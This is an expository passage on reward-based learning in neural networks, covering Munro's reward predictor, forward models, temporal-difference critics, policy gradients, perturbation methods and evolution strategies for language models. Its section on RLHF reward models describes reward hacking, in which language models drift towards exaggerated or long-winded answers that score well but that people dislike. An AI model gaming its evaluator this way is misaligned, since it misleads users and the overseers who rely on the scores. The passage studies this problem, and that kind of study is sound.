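Munro tested this arrangement in *A Dual Back-Propagation Scheme for Scalar Reward Learning* (1987). The predictor's weights move down the gradient of the squared difference between actual and predicted reward, while the acting network's weights move up the gradient of the predicted reward. At the predictor's output unit, the backward pass starts with (actual − predicted) × slope when training the predictor and with 1 × slope when training the acting network. The remaining steps are the same for both.

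In the first experiment, the acting network had two inputs, each −1 or +1, and two output units, which had to learn AND and OR. The reward depended on how far the two outputs were from the correct pair. The reported figures fit the formula 0.8 × e^(−2 × distance). This gives a maximum of 0.8 when both outputs are correct, and 0.015 when one is at the wrong end of its range.

The predictor learned first, during a phase Munro calls "flailing", in which the output units gave random values regardless of the input. Learning was too slow when the random values covered the whole range, so he restricted them to −1 and +1. The predictor needed about 50,000 to 60,000 presentations to find which outputs earned the most reward. With targets, the one-layer rule needed only four corrections to learn OR.

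Munro then fixed the predictor's weights and trained the acting network. The table shows the results for the input (−1, +1), for which the right outputs are −1 and +1. The results for (+1, −1) were almost identical.

| Presentations | Outputs | Predicted reward | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | −0.60 and 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| 100,000 | −0.83 and 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.51 |

After 20,000 presentations the predicted reward was already higher than the maximum possible reward, probably because the flailing phase had covered only outputs of exactly −1 and +1. The predictor therefore had no examples of how quickly the reward falls off between them, and it predicted a broad plateau where the true reward has a narrow peak. The acting network quickly reached the plateau, where it had almost no slope to follow. Over the next 80,000 presentations the predicted reward rose by only 0.02, although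 the actual reward nearly doubled.

In this case the acting network still moved in the right direction. The second experiment had a worse failure. Munro added a third input that reversed both correct outputs when it was on, and the flailing phase grew to about 150,000 presentations. For the input (−1, −1, −1), both outputs should have been −1. After 300,000 further presentations they were −0.90 and 1.00, so the second output was completely wrong. The predicted reward was 0.07 and the actual reward was 0.015, so the predictor had correctly identified a bad answer. But an output unit has almost no slope at the end of its range, so the corrections were too small to bring the second output back.

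The acting network depends on the predictor's slope, which can be wrong even where the prediction is accurate. The acting network also moves towards outputs whose reward the predictor overestimates. An obvious remedy for the first experiment would have been to keep training the predictor on the acting network's own outputs. The predictor would then have been trained on the outputs −0.60 and 0.62 with a target of 0.26.

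### Predicting the outcome instead of the reward

For the simulated arm discussed earlier, a network can learn to predict where the hand will end up instead of how good a movement will be. Engineers call such a network a forward model. Jordan and Rumelhart used forward models to solve the distal error problem in a series of papers, the best known of which appeared in 1992 under the name supervised learning with a distal teacher. *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning* (Jordan and Rumelhart, 1991) showed that supervised learning can work even when an unknown system lies between the actions and the desired outcomes.

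Training starts by trying commands and recording their results, which serve as targets for the forward model. The acting network, usually called the controller, then issues a command intended to produce a desired result. Back-propagating the difference between the desired and actual results through the forward model converts it into an error for each command, which is then back-propagated through the controller.

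Vijayakumar, in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, distinguishes three errors that could be used here. The prediction error (actual minus predicted result) is the right one for training the forward model. The controller can be trained on either the performance error (desired minus actual result) or the predicted performance error (desired minus predicted result).

The choice of error matters when the model is inaccurate. Suppose a command of size u moves the hand 2u centimetres, but the model predicts u centimetres. The desired distance is 10 centimetres and the current command is 3, so the hand moves 6 centimetres and the performance error is 4. The model's slope is 1, so the command's error is also 4, and with a rate of 0.1 the command rises to 3.4. Further corrections take it to 5, which moves the hand the desired 10 centimetres. With the predicted performance error, the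 corrections would stop at a command of 10, which moves the hand 20 centimetres.

A controller can learn to be accurate from an inaccurate model, as long as the model's slopes have the right sign and the errors come from real results. Munro's acting network doesn't have this protection, because its corrections don't use the actual reward. Measuring the actual reward wouldn't help in the same way, because there is usually no known reward value at which to stop.

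A forward model also gets more feedback from each movement, because the position of the hand is several numbers rather than a single reward, and the same model works for every goal. Jordan and Jacobs, in *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling*, add that such a model depends only on the system under control, so it stays valid while the controller changes and the two can learn one after the other. But somebody has to specify the desired result. That is easy for the position of a hand, but a reader who dislikes an essay usually hasn't specified the effect it should have had.

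Agents with a world model learn to predict how their actions change the situation and how much reward each situation brings, and then practise on sequences of predicted situations. Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019, back-propagated the gradient of predicted future rewards through these sequences to train the network that chooses actions.

### Critics for delayed reward

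A predictor of immediate reward is of little use in chess, where the reward is zero until the end. A critic instead predicts the total of all future rewards. Most methods count later rewards for less, by multiplying them by a discount factor γ (gamma) for every step of delay:

value = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. Barto explains that a γ of zero makes only the next reward matter, while a γ close to 1 gives distant rewards nearly full weight.

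The critic could wait until the end of the game and use the total as its target. Temporal-difference learning uses an earlier target, made up of the next reward and the critic's own prediction for the next situation:

target = next reward + γ × predicted value of the next situation

In *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, Barto, Sutton and Watkins describe this as the standard supervised rule with an unusual target. If the critic is a network with hidden units, back-propagation computes the weight changes.

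Suppose a game always passes through positions A, B and C and then ends with a reward of 1. Let γ be 0.9, let all predictions start at zero, and let each correction close half the gap between prediction and target.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After game 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After game 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After game 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| In the long run | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first game, only C's prediction changes, because C is the only position directly followed by a reward. In the second game, the target for B is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so B's prediction rises to 0.225. A's prediction first changes in the third game. The reward's influence moves back one position per game, and learning continues until all the predictions are correct.

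A prediction can be a useful target even when the true result will arrive soon. Sutton showed in 1988 that such a target is often a better estimate of the expected total than the total that actually follows, a result that Barto and his co-authors call surprising. A lucky move near the end may decide a single game, whereas the prediction for the next position reflects many earlier games.

Once the critic is accurate, each move can get immediate feedback. If a player in position B, worth 0.9, makes a blunder that leads to a position worth 0.2, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The target minus the prediction is 0.18 − 0.9 = −0.72, so the blunder counts as bad immediately, even if the opponent misses it and the player goes on to win.

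*Neuronlike Adaptive Elements That Can Solve Difficult Learning Control Problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) describes a well-known early system of this kind. The system had to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart reached the end of its track. One element chose the pushes, and a second, the critic, turned the rare failure signal into an evaluation of every push. Both had a single layer of weights, which was enough because the designers had divided the possible situations into boxes by hand.

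In *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, Anderson (1987) removed the boxes and gave the system only the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. He compared networks with and without hidden units over runs of 500,000 steps.

| Method | Steps before failure, at the end of a run | Failures per run |
|---|---|---|
| Random pushes | 12 | about 40,000 |
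| One layer of weights | 16 | 27,000 |
| Two layers of weights | 120,000 | 8,000 |

The hidden units mattered mainly in the critic. A weighted sum of the four measurements is enough to choose good pushes, but it can't represent how dangerous a situation is. The pole is likely to fall if it leans right and is moving right, or leans left and is moving left. It is safer when it is moving against its lean. The two safer cases are at opposite corners, as in exclusive-or. The critic could learn this pattern with hidden units because it had a target at every step, even though the environment signaled only failures.

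### Using the critic's slope

In both pole-balancing systems, the critic only scored the pushes, so the action network still had to try pushes at random and make the better ones more likely, much as in REINFORCE. If the critic also receives the action as an input, the derivative of its output with respect to the action can show directly how to change the action.

Jordan and Jacobs did this for the same task. Their model predicted the inverse of the number of steps left before failure, so a prediction of 0.25 means four steps. If the prediction for the next moment is 0.25, the target for the present one is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and at the moment of failure the target is 1. Training changed the controller's weights to lower the prediction towards zero, which corresponds to never failing. Of 20 runs, 18 learned to balance the pole, although only 15 of 10,000 weight settings in the surrounding region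 could balance it.

The time to failure depends on how well the controller acts, so this model depends on the controller, unlike the forward model of an arm. Jordan and Jacobs therefore trained both at once, with a higher learning rate for the model so that it could keep up with the changes in the controller.

They also identified a more subtle problem. The controller computes the action from the situation, so a model that receives both gets the same information twice. Suppose the situation is a number s, the controller always chooses the action u = 2s, and the true result is u − s, which is then always s. A model that ignores the action and predicts s is always right, and so is one that predicts 3s − u. The true slope with respect to the action is 1, but these models have slopes of 0 and −1, so the first gives the controller no correction and the second changes its action in the wrong direction.

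Jordan and Jacobs reduced the problem by giving the weights from the action a learning rate three times that of the weights from the situation. Brody's *Fast Learning with Predictive Forward Models* added another model that cancels the repeated information and encodes how the actions vary during exploration. This made learning to balance the pole about 50 to 100 times faster. Random variation in the actions helps for the same reason: only actions that differ from 2s can distinguish the three models.

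Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, put the use of the critic's slope on a firmer footing. Suppose that the actions are continuous, such as forces, and that the acting network always gives the same action in the same situation. They proved that the gradient of expected reward is then the average, over the situations the network encounters, of

(slope of the true value with respect to the action) × (slope of the action with respect to the weight)

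This is the chain rule, but the result was not obvious, because changing the weights also changes which situations the network will encounter. The proof shows that the formula needs no term for this effect. Many researchers had believed that such a gradient did not exist, or that computing it required a model of the environment.

The main benefit is that the method needs fewer samples when an action has many components. REINFORCE has to vary every component to find which ones matter, while one backward pass through a critic gives the slope for all of them. Silver and his colleagues found a large advantage on tasks with many action components, including controlling a simulated octopus arm. The learner still has to explore, so it adds random variation to its actions while it gathers experience.

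The theorem applies to the true value, but a learner has only the critic's approximation. Silver and colleagues warn that following an approximate critic's gradient may not increase the reward. They describe a class of critics that can replace the true value without changing the gradient, but one condition is that the critic minimises the error in its slope, whereas temporal-difference learning trains its predictions.

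### Why the errors are mostly on the high side

Even if a critic's errors are random, the acting network will tend to choose actions that the critic overestimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the critic's estimate for each is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. At least one estimate is +1 in three cases out of four, so the higher estimate averages 0.5, although both actions are worth 0. In temporal-difference learning the error also spreads, because each overestimate becomes part of the target for the situation before it.

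*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) showed that this overestimation also occurs in methods that follow a critic's slope. Its remedy, part of an algorithm called TD3, is to train two critics and use the lower prediction in the target. In the example, adding a second critic with independent errors changes the average estimate for the chosen action from 0.5 to −0.25. The remedy can therefore cause underestimation, and *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that several experiments have found this in practice. Underestimation is usually less harmful, because training does not push the acting network toward actions that the critic underestimates.

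### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models use a learned predictor of reward when no program can check an answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes several answers to the same request, and people choose the ones they prefer. A reward model learns to give each answer a score that fits these choices. The predicted probability that people prefer the first of two answers is usually the logistic function of the first score minus the second, so scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

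Training a language model differs from Munro's method because text consists of discrete tokens. A token can't change by a small amount, so the derivative of the score with respect to the text can't be used directly. Trainers therefore normally treat the score as an ordinary reward and use a policy gradient, which still trains the language model to increase a predicted reward but doesn't back-propagate through the reward model.

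The method can work very well. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from a 175-billion-parameter model without such training. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model's good fit to the collected preferences guarantees little once the language model is trained to maximise its score. Training changes the language model's answers, and the reward model may score the new ones wrongly. The language model then typically gives repetitive, long-winded or exaggerated answers that score well but that people dislike.

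*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses three possible answers to illustrate the problem. Before training, the model gives the first two with probability 0.49 each and the third with probability 0.02. The answers' true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The predicted reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant score. If the irrelevant score is 0 for the first two answers and 1 for the third, the predicted rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer has the highest predicted reward.

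RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(predicted reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a weaker penalty means stronger optimisation for predicted reward.

| Penalty λ | Probability of the worst answer | Average predicted reward | Average true quality |
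|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.454 | 0.743 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.495 | 0.794 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.525 | 0.818 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.559 | 0.780 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.626 | 0.471 |

At first the quality improves, because the reward model correctly scores the first answer above the second. As the penalty weakens further, the third answer, initially rare, becomes the most common. The predicted reward rises throughout, so it doesn't show when the quality starts to fall.

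Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this pattern, which researchers call over-optimisation, in language models in 2023. They used a stronger "gold-standard" reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recounts that the predicted reward kept improving as training moved the model away from its starting point, while the gold-standard reward peaked and then fell.

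A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports over-optimisation in other methods too. These include direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and choosing the highest-scoring of several answers, which involves no further training. The decline can begin during the first pass through the training data. Evaluators that reason better are not necessarily harder to fool.

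The survey concludes that optimisation systematically pushes a model towards answers whose faults the evaluator can't detect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) instead treats a growing gap between predicted reward and true performance as something to measure in each case, since true performance can improve, stay the same or get worse as predicted reward rises. The three-answer example supports this more cautious view, because moderate optimisation improved the true quality, and even the strongest optimisation would have done so without the irrelevant score. The quality declines only if the reward model rates another answer above the best one and the language model sometimes gives that answer.

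The penalty λ is the standard remedy, but its best value depends on errors that nobody knows in advance. In the example, 0.1 is better than 0.2 or 0.05, but only the column for true quality shows this. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends testing the final model on human judgements not used in training, as well as with adversarial prompts and safety tests.

Another approach lowers the predicted reward wherever the reward model is unreliable. One version considers a range of plausible reward functions and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case, but this can be too cautious. Suppose answer A would earn 0.6 under either of two plausible reward functions, while B would earn 0.9 under one and 0.5 under the other. This version chooses A, because its worst case is 0.6 and B's is 0.5. The 2026 paper on robust regret optimisation instead compares each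 choice with the best one under the same reward function. A falls short of the best by at most 0.3 and B by at most 0.1, so this method chooses B.

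## Sending one reward to every unit, with no backward pass

The methods so far obtain an error at the outputs, or a slope from a predictor, and then use a backward pass to train the hidden units. A third approach needs no backward pass. Every unit, including the hidden ones, varies its output at random, and all units receive the same reward after each attempt. Each unit then changes according to whether its own variations tended to come with higher or lower rewards.

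The OR-minus-AND network from the worked example shows how a hidden unit can learn this way. Suppose hidden units A and B and the output unit each give 1 or 0 at random, with probabilities set by their logistic curves. For the input (1, 0), A gives 1 with probability 0.622 and B with probability 0.378, and the reward is 1 if the network answers 1. The network gets the reward 64% of the time when A gives 1 and 41% of the time when A gives 0, so A should give 1 more often. Working this out requires only a record of A's outputs and the rewards that followed, without any information about B, the output unit or the weight between them.

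The REINFORCE formula does this automatically, because Williams's proof covers every random unit in a network, not only the output units. In this example, A's delta averages 0.054, close to the 0.058 that the backward pass gave when the hidden units were not random.

The disadvantage is noise, because the random choices of B and the output unit also affect the reward. Without a baseline, a single estimate of A's delta is typically off by 0.34, about six times the average. When only the output unit was random and the backward pass computed A's delta, the typical error was 0.05. The broadcast method therefore needs about 50 times as many attempts for the same relative accuracy, even in a network of three units.

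### The reward-penalty rule

Barto and Anandan introduced the associative reward-penalty rule in 1985, and Barto and Jordan applied it to networks with several layers in 1987. For a connection from unit j to unit i, the rule is

change in weight = ρ × r × (xᵢ − pᵢ) × xⱼ + ρ × λ × (1 − r) × (1 − xᵢ − pᵢ) × xⱼ

Here r is the reward, between 0 and 1. The receiving unit's output xᵢ is 1 or 0, and pᵢ was its probability of being 1. The signal from the sending unit is xⱼ. The learning rate ρ (rho) is typically 0.3, and the penalty strength λ (lambda) is typically 0.01.

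The first half of the formula, the reward part, moves the unit's probability towards the output it just gave, in proportion to the reward. The second half, the penalty part, uses 1 − xᵢ as the target, which applies Ackley and Littman's "be like its opposite" assumption to hidden units as well as output units. The table shows both parts for a unit with a probability of 0.6, before multiplying by ρ and xⱼ.

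| Output | Reward | Reward part | Penalty part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.003 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.006 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.004 |

The tiny penalty part keeps units from settling too early. If a unit's output doesn't affect the reward, the reward part averages zero and the penalty part averages λ × (1 − r) × (1 − 2p), which slowly pulls the probability p towards 0.5. A unit that has come to give 1 almost every time will then start to vary again. The pull disappears when the reward reaches 1, so a network that has solved its task can settle.

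### A test against back-propagation

Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan, in *AR-P learning applied to a network model of cortical area 7a*, tested the rule on a task that part of the monkey brain seems to perform. The task is to find the direction of a spot of light relative to the head. Because the spot's position on the retina changes whenever the eye moves, the network has to combine that position with the direction of gaze. Zipser and Andersen had already trained a network to do this by back-propagation, and its hidden units came to respond much like the neurons in area 7a of the cortex.

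The new network had 64 input units for the retina and 32 for eye position, and all its hidden and output units were stochastic. It learned the task in about as many sweeps as back-propagation needed, though its learning curve was much noisier. In about 200 simulations, back-propagation got stuck in local minima around 5% of the time, and the reward-penalty rule less than 1%. Both kinds of network did extremely well on new combinations of retinal and eye position that pointed in familiar directions, and less well on new directions.

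The hidden units in the two networks were also alike. As in area 7a, a unit's response to the light rose or fell roughly in proportion to the angle of gaze. The weights from one method worked in the other kind of network, with no appreciable loss of accuracy on a given training pattern. Since two such different rules produce the same kind of hidden unit, the resemblance to real neurons in Zipser and Andersen's result is not evidence that the brain uses either rule. Mazzoni and colleagues attribute the resemblance to the network's layered structure and to supervised training.

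The training was still supervised, because the reward came from known targets. A program compared each output unit with its desired value, combined the errors into a single number and subtracted it from 1. The reward ranged from 0 when the answer was more than 80 degrees off to 1 when it was exact, so it gave the network much more information than a good-or-bad verdict would. The experiment shows that hidden units can learn without a backward pass, but not that the network could have learned without a teacher. An animal might get a similar signal by reaching for the object and noticing how far it missed.

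### Adding noise to units or to weights

Units don't have to be random themselves for this approach to work. A trainer can run an ordinary network once as it is and once with a little noise, and compare the losses. Node perturbation adds the noise to the units' weighted sums, and weight perturbation adds it to the weights. For weight perturbation, with noise of typical size σ (sigma), the update is

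change in weight = −rate × (loss with noise − loss without noise) × noise / σ²

Node perturbation uses the same formula with the unit's noise, multiplied by the signal that arrives along the connection.

Suppose a network has two weights, and the slopes of the loss are −0.5 for the first and 0.2 for the second. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 would change the weights by +0.5 and −0.2. A trainer who doesn't know the slopes adds either 0.01 or −0.01 to each weight.

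| Noise | Change in loss | Change in first weight | Change in second weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 and +0.01 | −0.003 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| +0.01 and −0.01 | −0.007 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| Average | | +0.5 | −0.2 |

The other two combinations of noise have the opposite signs and give the same updates. The update in the first row moves the second weight the wrong way, but the average update is exactly right. Each update also lowers the loss overall if the learning rate is small enough. Cauwenberghs showed in *A Fast Stochastic Error-Descent Algorithm for Supervised Learning and Optimization* that this is true of any small perturbation, because the update either repeats a change that helped or reverses one that hurt.

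### What the noise costs

Werfel, Xie and Seung (2003), in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, calculated how much slower these methods are for a network with N inputs, M linear output units and no hidden units. Every method has a highest usable learning rate, above which the error grows instead of shrinking. The limits are:

- following the gradient: 2/(N + 2)
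- node perturbation: 2/((M + 2)(N + 2))
- weight perturbation: 2/((MN + 2)(N + 2))

With 20 inputs and 25 outputs, the network has 500 weights. The last column of the table follows from the same formulas and leaves out a small error that the network can never remove because of the noise.

| Method | Highest learning rate | Examples needed to halve the error, at the best rate |
|---|---|---|
| Following the gradient | 0.091 | 15 |
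| Node perturbation | 0.0034 | 410 |
| Weight perturbation | 0.00018 | 7,700 |

In large networks, following the gradient, as back-propagation does, can be faster than node perturbation by a factor of about M, and node perturbation can be faster than weight perturbation by a factor of about N. The difference in speed comes from the number of independent noise values in each attempt, which is M when the noise is added to the units and MN when it is added to the weights. A weight perturbation explores all 500 dimensions, but the gradient for a given example points in only one direction, so it takes about 500 attempts to average out the noise in the other directions.

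Cauwenberghs had expected a much smaller slowdown. He argued from the length of the updates that the top speed falls only with the square root of the number of weights, so 500 weights would slow learning by a factor of about 22, not 500. Werfel and colleagues calculated when the error decreases from one step to the next and found that the slowdown grows in proportion to the number of weights. Their simulations closely matched this calculation.

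However, if all three methods use the same learning rate, and it is well below the limit for weight perturbation, their average learning curves are identical apart from the small remaining error. At such rates, the movements in irrelevant directions are too small to affect the loss much. Werfel and colleagues saw the same pattern in a network with a hidden layer and ten units in each layer. At a rate of 0.0004, the three curves matched. At 0.004, weight perturbation no longer reached a low error, and at 0.04 node perturbation failed too.

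The noise therefore slows learning but doesn't limit what a network can learn. The calculation assumes that every direction matters equally, which Werfel and colleagues describe as a kind of worst case. Perturbation methods are at less of a disadvantage if only a few directions affect the loss.

### Getting more out of each perturbation

The trainer can also find slopes from perturbations by solving equations instead of averaging. In the example with two weights, each row of the table gives one equation. The slopes add up to −0.3, and the first minus the second is −0.7, so the slopes are exactly −0.5 and 0.2. If the trainer had drawn the first row twice and the second row once, the average update would have been +0.43 and −0.03, but the equations would still have given the right slopes.

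Le Cun, Galland and Hinton used this idea in *GEMINI* (1988). Their method adds noise only at the first hidden layer, and the noise spreads to the later layers. At each layer, a single linear unit learns to predict the change in the loss from the disturbances in that layer. It learns by the one-layer rule, with the measured change as its target, and its weights become estimates of the slopes. No hidden layer can be wider than the one before it, because a narrow layer can't disturb a wider one in enough independent ways.

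They trained a network with 1,226 weights and biases on 60 handwritten digits, an easy task. It classified all of them correctly after 11 sweeps, compared with 10 for back-propagation. The estimated gradient was within about 20 degrees of the true direction in the later layers but up to 50 degrees off in the first hidden layer, which suggests that learning can tolerate fairly large errors in the gradient. But each digit took 64 noisy forward passes, so the method needed far more computation than back-propagation.

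The method makes more sense where back-propagation can't be used. In a second test, the network controlled a simulated two-joint arm without a formula for how the joint angles determined the hand's position. It learned by measuring how its noise affected the distance between the hand and the goal. Because the arm moved in small steps, the slopes changed little between steps, and the network could start from its old estimates. It then needed as few as five noisy passes per step.

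### The dispute over exclusive-or

Another group of models uses the broadcast signal only for punishment. In a network described by Chialvo and Bak in 1999, one attempt goes as follows:

1. The hidden unit with the largest weighted input fires, and the other hidden units stay silent.
2. The output unit with the strongest connection from that hidden unit fires.
3. If the answer is right, nothing changes.
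4. If the answer is wrong, every connection between units that fired becomes weaker.

The error signal goes to the whole network, but only the few connections that were just active respond to it. This makes it easier to assign blame, since most of the network had no part in the answer.

Klemm, Bornholdt and Schuster (2000), in *Beyond Hebb*, reported that this rule can't learn exclusive-or in a small network. The network had two inputs plus a third that was always on, three hidden units, and one output unit for each possible answer. After 100,000 trials, the error was still close to the 50% expected from guessing. They attributed this to interference between the patterns. A connection that helps with one pattern may also contribute to a mistake on another, and punishing it immediately then destroys what was useful for the first.

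Their remedy was to give each connection a counter, which goes up by one when the connection takes part in a wrong answer and down by one when it takes part in a right one, but never below zero. The connection weakens only when a failure would take the counter above a fixed limit. With a limit of two, for example, the first two failures in a row have no effect and the third weakens the connection. A limit of one was enough for the network to learn exclusive-or quickly, and higher limits let it learn with more randomness in its firing.

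In 2001, Bak and Chialvo replied in *Adaptive learning by extremal dynamics and negative feedback* that their original rule has no such difficulty. With the same arrangement of inputs and outputs and the same minimum of three hidden units, their network solved exclusive-or in as few as tens of presentations. Larger hidden layers learned faster, up to about 20 units.

In Bak and Chialvo's model, the unit with the largest input always fires, while Klemm and his co-authors usually chose the firing unit at random, with better odds for larger inputs. This difference can't fully explain the disagreement, because Klemm and his co-authors also tested the version without randomness and still found a high error.

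The size of the penalty may matter more. Klemm and colleagues always subtracted 1, whereas Bak and Chialvo allowed either a fixed amount or a random number between 0 and 1. With a fixed penalty of 1, two weights that start 0.3 apart will always differ by 0.3 plus or minus a whole number, so the network can reach only some combinations of weights. Random penalties remove this restriction, but neither group tested this explanation.

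The two sides disagreed less about networks with noise. Bak and Chialvo recommend a more tolerant version of their rule for these networks, which punishes a connection much less if it has ever contributed to a right answer, perhaps by a hundredth of the usual amount. This version also requires each connection to store something about its past, though a single yes or no is enough.

Bak and Chialvo also trained networks on parity with up to six inputs. They report that learning time grows as a power of the problem's size, with an exponent of about 1.4. They measure size by the number of input patterns, which doubles with each extra input, so one more input multiplies the learning time by about 2.6. The networks had 3,000 hidden units, whereas the hand-built parity network described earlier needs only one per input.

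### Whether the brain learns this way

Much of this research began with doubts that the brain could run back-propagation. Taken literally, back-propagation would require detailed error signals to travel backwards along nerve fibres, or along a separate set of connections with matching strengths. Each connection would also need information about errors in later layers. Werfel and colleagues add that the units would have to distinguish activity signals from error signals and treat them differently.

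A broadcast reward fits the known biology better. Small clusters of neurons send fibres to entire areas of the cortex, so one signal can reach a great many cells. Klemm and colleagues cite experiments on the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, in which the chemical messenger dopamine changed whether connections weakened after activity. Everything else the reward-penalty rule uses is available at the connection itself: the incoming signal, the receiving cell's usual firing rate and whether it has just fired. Real neurons also fire somewhat unpredictably, as the rule requires.

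These similarities are fairly loose. Mazzoni and colleagues did not intend their units as literal models of neurons, and Bak and Chialvo compare their model to a paper aeroplane, which flies but doesn't explain real aircraft. The scaling results are a more serious problem for the idea that a broadcast reward is the brain's only teaching signal. The number of attempts needed to learn grows with the number of units or connections that vary, and a brain has far more of both than any network in these experiments.

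Neuroscientists still doubt that the brain performs a literal backward pass, but they now take approximate versions more seriously. In 2016, Lillicrap and colleagues showed that networks can learn from errors sent back through fixed random connections, so the feedback weights don't have to match the forward weights. In a 2020 review, Lillicrap, Hinton and others argued that the brain's many feedback connections could nudge neurons' activity, and that these changes could serve as local error signals. A broadcast reward could work alongside such feedback, but how the brain divides the work between them is still an open question.

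### Evolution strategies on language models

Weight perturbation has recently had surprising success with language models, under the name evolution strategies. The name dates from the 1960s and comes from an analogy with mutation and selection. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the method to all the weights of models with up to eight billion parameters. One update goes as follows:

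1. Make 30 copies of the model and add different random noise to all the weights of each copy.
2. Let every copy answer the same questions, always choosing its most likely token, so that differences between the answers come only from the weights.
3. Score each copy, subtract the group's average score and divide by the standard deviation.
4. Multiply each copy's noise by its adjusted score, average the results, and add a small multiple of this average to the original weights.

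Because there is no backward pass, the program doesn't have to store the values from the forward pass. It doesn't have to store the noise either, since a random-number generator can reproduce it from the same starting number, called the seed.

The test task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the seven models. The policy-gradient column gives the best result from GRPO or PPO, an older method that uses a critic.

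| Model | Before training | Policy gradient | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The smallest model, in the first row, may be the most interesting case because it almost never succeeded before training. Sampling more answers from it rarely produces anything to reward. Adding noise to the weights changes the model itself, and some of the changed models may succeed where the original does not. Qiu and colleagues also point out that each of their attempts involves only one random choice, the noise in the weights, whereas a policy gradient depends on a random choice at every token.

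The large advantage in the table doesn't seem to be general. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO on a newer four-billion-parameter model, after tuning both methods.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies, 100 updates | Evolution strategies, 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
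| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

Evolution strategies were still slightly ahead after 300 updates, but on Countdown the gap was about 4 points instead of the 28 that Qiu and colleagues found for a three-billion-parameter model.

Other researchers have used far larger populations. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) reduced computation by building the noise for each weight matrix from two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, the simplest version needs 2,000 random numbers instead of a million. This made training billion-parameter models with large populations about a hundred times faster.

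They used populations of up to 1,048,576 to train a small language model from scratch, with weights that were all eight-bit integers. Back-propagation can't easily train such a model, because whole-number weights can't change by small amounts. The model reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a conventional model trained by back-propagation. The comparison model used plain gradient descent, though, rather than the more sophisticated variants usually used for language models. The experiment shows that training can work without a backward pass, but it doesn't show that training can work without targets, because the task provided one for every character.

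The population size needed also depends on the reward. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that when rewards are mostly zero, training stalls if too few copies earn a reward that differs from the others. Dividing by the standard deviation adds to the problem in small populations. With only two copies, the adjusted scores are always +1 and −1, no matter how much better one copy did than the other.

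### Why 30 copies can be enough

Werfel and colleagues' calculation implies that weight perturbation should need billions of attempts for each useful step in a network with seven billion weights. *Hyper-ES* (2026) similarly argues that a random direction in a space with so many dimensions is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the best one, so a small population is unlikely to contain a direction close to the best. It concludes that the direct method is ineffective and unstable for large models, and instead searches only among combinations of directions already known to be useful.

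One answer is that far fewer dimensions matter than the number of weights suggests. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that adjusting a few combinations of weights can work as well as adjusting all of them. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that a few steep directions account for most of the improvement, and that their number does not grow in proportion to model size. Many different random perturbations then help because each contains a little of these directions. This is the favourable case that Werfel and colleagues mentioned.

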